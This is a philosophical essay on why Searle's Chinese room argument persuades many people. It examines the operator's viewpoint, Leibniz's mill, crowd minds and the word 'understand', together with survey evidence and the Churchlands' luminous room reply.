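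In 1993 Harnad joked that he and Searle might be the only two people who thought the argument absolutely right. In 2020 nearly 700 philosophers agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand, but Bourget and Chalmers hadn't asked them whether they accepted his argument. It is possible to agree with Searle's conclusion and reject the argument. Copeland thinks that SAM understood nothing and that Searle's inference is invalid, and a defender of the Robot Reply can say that the room doesn't understand because it has no camera. The question also didn't specify whether "Chinese room" meant the man, the system or a virtual mind, and most of Searle's critics would answer "doesn't understand" if they took it to mean the man.

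Another answer in the same survey suggests that many of those who agree with Searle's verdict don't share his wider view of computers. At the leading departments, 43 per cent said that some future AI systems will be conscious. That figure and the 66 per cent who denied that the room understands add up to more than 100. Unless quite different people answered the two questions, some philosophers must have given both answers. (They needn't be contradicting Searle even then, since he allows that an artificial machine could be conscious for some reason other than its program.)

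The verdict is less popular among people who build computer systems. Damper wrote in 2004 that the AI community generally agreed that the argument was wrong but still disagreed about where. An account of the argument's appeal therefore has to explain why many people share a reaction to the story without accepting the reasoning, and why some audiences resist that reaction.

### Seeing the room through the operator's eyes

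Searle tells the story in the first person, and the reader can follow only the operator's thoughts. Hofstadter thought this was why readers side with the operator. If he was right, the conclusion should seem less obvious when the story has no operator, or when readers are used to looking at such systems from outside.

A little evidence supports the second prediction. Damper taught in a department of electronics and computer science, and his students were especially persuaded by the reply that any intelligence the room has is in the manual, which a knowledgeable engineer compiled. They were apparently thinking more about the engineer's work than the operator's experience. This is only a lecturer's impression of his own classes, but it suggests that people can read the story without adopting the operator's point of view.

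The evidence fits the first prediction less well. Searle's beer cans have nobody inside them, and most people still find it absurd that they might be thirsty. Turing's paper machine for chess keeps the operator but changes the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts its operator in a closed room, where he exchanges moves under the door with people outside. It then asks whether he knows how to play chess, or whether the system of man, manuals and paper is playing. The reader sees this room from the same position as Searle's, but "the system is playing chess" sounds much less strange than "the system understands Chinese". If other readers have the same reaction, the operator's viewpoint can't be the whole explanation.

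### Leibniz's mill

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz describes a similar case with no operator in his *Monadology* of 1714. He imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

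The Chinese room may persuade people because they can follow everything the operator does. He compares two shapes, turns a page and copies out a third shape. None of this involves understanding Chinese, and it is hard to believe that doing much more of it would make a difference.

If people are persuaded because they can watch the room's workings and see nothing that understands, they should react the same way to anything whose workings they can watch, including a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a visitor who walked between the neurons of an enlarged brain would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitter. Leibniz could accept the visitor's reaction because he didn't think that matter could perceive at all. But Searle believes that brains produce understanding, so he has to say that the visitor would be wrong to conclude that nothing in the brain understands. He therefore can't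 rely on the same reaction to the room.

It also follows that people should be more likely to credit a machine with a mind when they can't see how it works. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2024 survey mentioned earlier, which questioned 838 members of the American public as well as the 582 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 was 1 per cent among the researchers and 5 per cent among the public. The researchers, who know the steps best, gave the lower estimate, as Leibniz's example would lead one to expect. But they gave the higher estimate for 2100, so knowing how present systems work doesn't seem to have persuaded them that no machine could have experiences. The two groups also differ in many ways besides their knowledge of computing.

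### The word "understand"

The chess example suggests that part of the resistance comes from the verb "understand". To many people it implies an inner experience of grasping something, while "play", "translate" and "calculate" suggest only doing a task. The hero of Dneprov's stadium story readily says that the 1,400 students translated a Portuguese sentence, although none of them knew at the time that they were doing so. He denies only that anybody's *thinking* produced the translation.

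The PhilPapers survey offers some indirect support. Philosophers who were dualists about consciousness, believing it to be something over and above the physical, were less likely to say that the room understands. The correlation was −0.35 among 691 people, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 no relation. This is to be expected if people decide whether the room understands by asking themselves whether it is conscious, but also if some philosophers distrust mechanical accounts of the mind in general. Only 22 per cent of respondents were dualists, so dualism can't explain why two-thirds denied that the room understands.

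Bourget and Chalmers also found that philosophers' answers about the room did not differ significantly depending on whether they were asked which animals and machines are conscious before or after the question about the room. Answering the consciousness question first might have made them more likely to have consciousness in mind when judging the room, so the result is evidence against the explanation. It is weak evidence, though, because most professional philosophers will have made up their minds about the Chinese room years before.

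If the argument persuades because of the verb "understand", readers may be right that nothing in the story gives them a reason to expect an experience of understanding. Their mistake would be to apply this judgement to every kind of understanding, including kinds that might not require experience.

### Minds made of crowds

People also hesitate to attribute experiences to anything made of widely separated parts. Philosophers had used this reaction against functionalism before Searle did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lawrence Davis gave a talk at MIT in 1974 in which he described a robot with telephone lines and offices full of staff in place of nerves. When the staff carried out the right procedures, a functionalist would have to say that the robot felt pain as real as any person's, even if everyone in the offices was calm and bored.

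In Block's nation of China thought experiment, citizens reproduce the pattern of a brain in pain by telephoning one another. They don't have to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. Most readers find it implausible that the population as a whole could be in pain while no single member felt any. Penrose relied on the same reaction when he enlarged Searle's room to the size of India.

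How much weight this reaction deserves depends partly on how widely people share it. English speakers commonly say that a company wants a tax cut or knows about a fault in its product. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported in 2008 that people found such sentences natural, but found it odd to say that a company was feeling something. That would fit a general human reluctance to credit groups with experience, as distinct from beliefs and plans. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian questioned whether the reluctance is general in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010). They compared people in the United States and Hong Kong and found that it was partly cultural. They concluded that we can learn nothing about what consciousness is from the mere implausibility of a conscious group.

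Neither study shows what people would say about a nation wired up like a brain. People who accept a sentence about a company's feelings may mean only that its employees have those feelings, and people who find such a sentence odd may simply never have heard one like it.

A reluctance to credit crowds with minds also explains some of Searle's examples better than others. It applies to the Chinese gym, where a crowd of men pass tokens. But the original room contains only one man and some paper, and when he memorises the rulebook, only the man is left. People still say that nothing in him understands Chinese, and this reluctance can't explain why.

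### A premise that sounds true

The simplest explanation is that people find Searle's third premise plausible and take the room to illustrate it. Anyone who has copied out an address in an alphabet they can't read knows that a person can handle symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. On this explanation, the story is little more than a reminder of something readers already believe, and Searle himself describes it that way.

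If so, the premise should appeal even to philosophers who don't particularly like the room, and the survey suggests that it does. Bourget and Chalmers asked what gives mental states their intentionality, and 35 per cent of respondents chose causal or teleological theories, which include those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. On those theories, the program alone doesn't determine what a symbol means. Fewer than 10 per cent chose inferential theories, which come closest to treating the right relations among symbols as enough for meaning. A philosopher can therefore agree with Searle that form isn't enough for meaning, for reasons developed in a different debate, and still disagree with him about whether a robot could understand.

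Unlike the others, this explanation gives people a reason for their verdict, not merely a cause. The reason isn't conclusive, because copying an address shows only that a particular person can handle particular symbols without understanding them, while the premise says that no amount or arrangement of symbol handling could ever be enough for understanding. Paul and Patricia Churchland thought people accept the stronger claim because they can't imagine how it could be false.

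### The luminous room

The Churchlands made their case in their 1990 *Scientific American* article. They go back to the 1860s, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and imagine a critic who answers him with an argument like Searle's:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.
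4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

To support the third premise, the critic describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light. But the room stays pitch dark, and the critic declares it inconceivable that anyone could make real light just by moving forces around.

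The critic describes the room accurately, but his conclusion is wrong. Waving the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, the same basic kind of waves as light. If the man waves it three times a second, the waves oscillate at that rate, while visible light oscillates roughly 500 trillion times a second. The waves in the room oscillate much too slowly, and are too weak, for an eye to detect. The critic could see no connection between magnets and brightness, so he concluded that there was none.

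The Churchlands objected that Searle treats his third premise as obvious, when it is a claim about what symbol manipulation can and can't do that only research could settle. They did not conclude that a computer running Searle's program would understand Chinese. They doubted that traditional machines would ever have minds, and had more hope for networks organised like a brain.

Searle answered that the comparison fails because formal symbols lack the kind of physical powers that electromagnetic radiation has. Scientists could investigate the radiation's physical effects and find out that some of it is visible. In his view, a symbol, as a symbol, only brings about the next step of the program, so nobody needs to wait for further research into the hidden properties of 0s and 1s.

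This is a good answer if a running program is nothing but form. But a running program is also a machine whose states cause one another, and Searle can't say that we already know everything such an organisation can do. His answer also overlooks that we may know everything about 0s and 1s and still not know what understanding consists of. Maxwell's critic was in a similar position. He could have insisted that everyone knew what forces do, which is push and pull things, but he lacked a theory of light as much as a theory of magnets.

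Still, the luminous room gives strong AI only limited support. Maxwell backed his claim that light is electromagnetic by calculating how fast electromagnetic waves should travel and finding that the answer agreed with the measured speed of light. Nobody has derived understanding from a theory of computation in a comparable way. The Churchlands have shown that it is a mistake to argue from "I can't see how" to "it can't be", but believers in strong AI still have to explain how computation could produce understanding.

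Harnad's contrast between life and mind suggests a further objection to the comparison with light. He drew the contrast partly in reply to Churchland, who had compared doubts about explaining the mind with the old doubts about explaining life. It applies to light too, because physics explains the waves and their effect on the eye but leaves the question of how brightness looks to somebody, which is again a question about minds. The comparison with light is therefore more convincing if understanding is a matter of ability or content than if it requires experience.

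### When an explanation counts against a belief

Explaining why people believe something does not by itself give a reason to think it false. A child may believe that Paris is in France only because a teacher told her so, and she is right. But an explanation does weaken a belief's value as evidence if whatever produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. A stopped clock may happen to show the right time, but it is no evidence of the time, because its hands would be in the same position at any other hour.

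A reader who denies that the system understands because the operator doesn't is relying on the operator's report that the Chinese means nothing to him. The operator would give the same report even if the system, or a virtual mind, understood every word. Similarly, the visitor to Leibniz's mill would see only moving parts inside a brain that was thinking, so seeing only moving parts in the room is not evidence about whether it understands.

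Cultural differences have a more limited effect. If people in two cultures have the same information and still disagree about whether a group can feel, something other than the information is influencing at least one of them. Both therefore have reason to be less confident, but the disagreement is not a reason to think that groups do feel.

By contrast, suppose a reader accepts Searle's third premise because she has noticed that the same string of symbols can be a true sum under two different interpretations. Her reason is relevant to whether the premise is true. She may be generalising too quickly, since a toy system of hyphens is very different from fluent Chinese, but an opponent still has to answer her reason and can't just explain why she finds it persuasive.

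Most readers probably can't tell which of these influences affects them, but they can learn something about it by changing the story. A reader who stops being sure once the operator is removed was relying on the operator. A reader who accepts that the system plays chess, but not that it understands chess, is probably thinking about conscious experience. A reader who gives the same verdict on pipes, crowds and silicon, but not on neurons, needs to explain what neurons do that the others don't.

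The beliefs of Searle's opponents can be explained in the same way. Harnad thinks that computationalists keep their view mainly because they are drawn to systems that people can consistently interpret *as if* they had minds. He says this appeal is strong enough to override both common sense and ordinary evidence. If he is right about the cause, it would produce their belief whether or not the belief was true, since fluent answers in Chinese would invite people to imagine someone who understood them even if no one was there.

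Damper reports that the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that thought experiments are useful in physics but not in the philosophy of mind, because there they take us too far from reality for our intuitions to be reliable. James Robert Brown, another philosopher of thought experiments, mildly disagreed about the Chinese room, saying there was enough background information to make it legitimate in principle.

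Brown is right about the operator. People have often looked at writing they can't read, and the extravagant parts of the story give them no reason to doubt that he would be in the same position. Wilkes's worry applies to the system. Fluent answers and a person's own sense of understanding ordinarily go together, but Searle's story separates them. A reader who trusts the operator's denial and a reader who trusts the Chinese answers are therefore both relying on a habit they formed in cases where the two went together.
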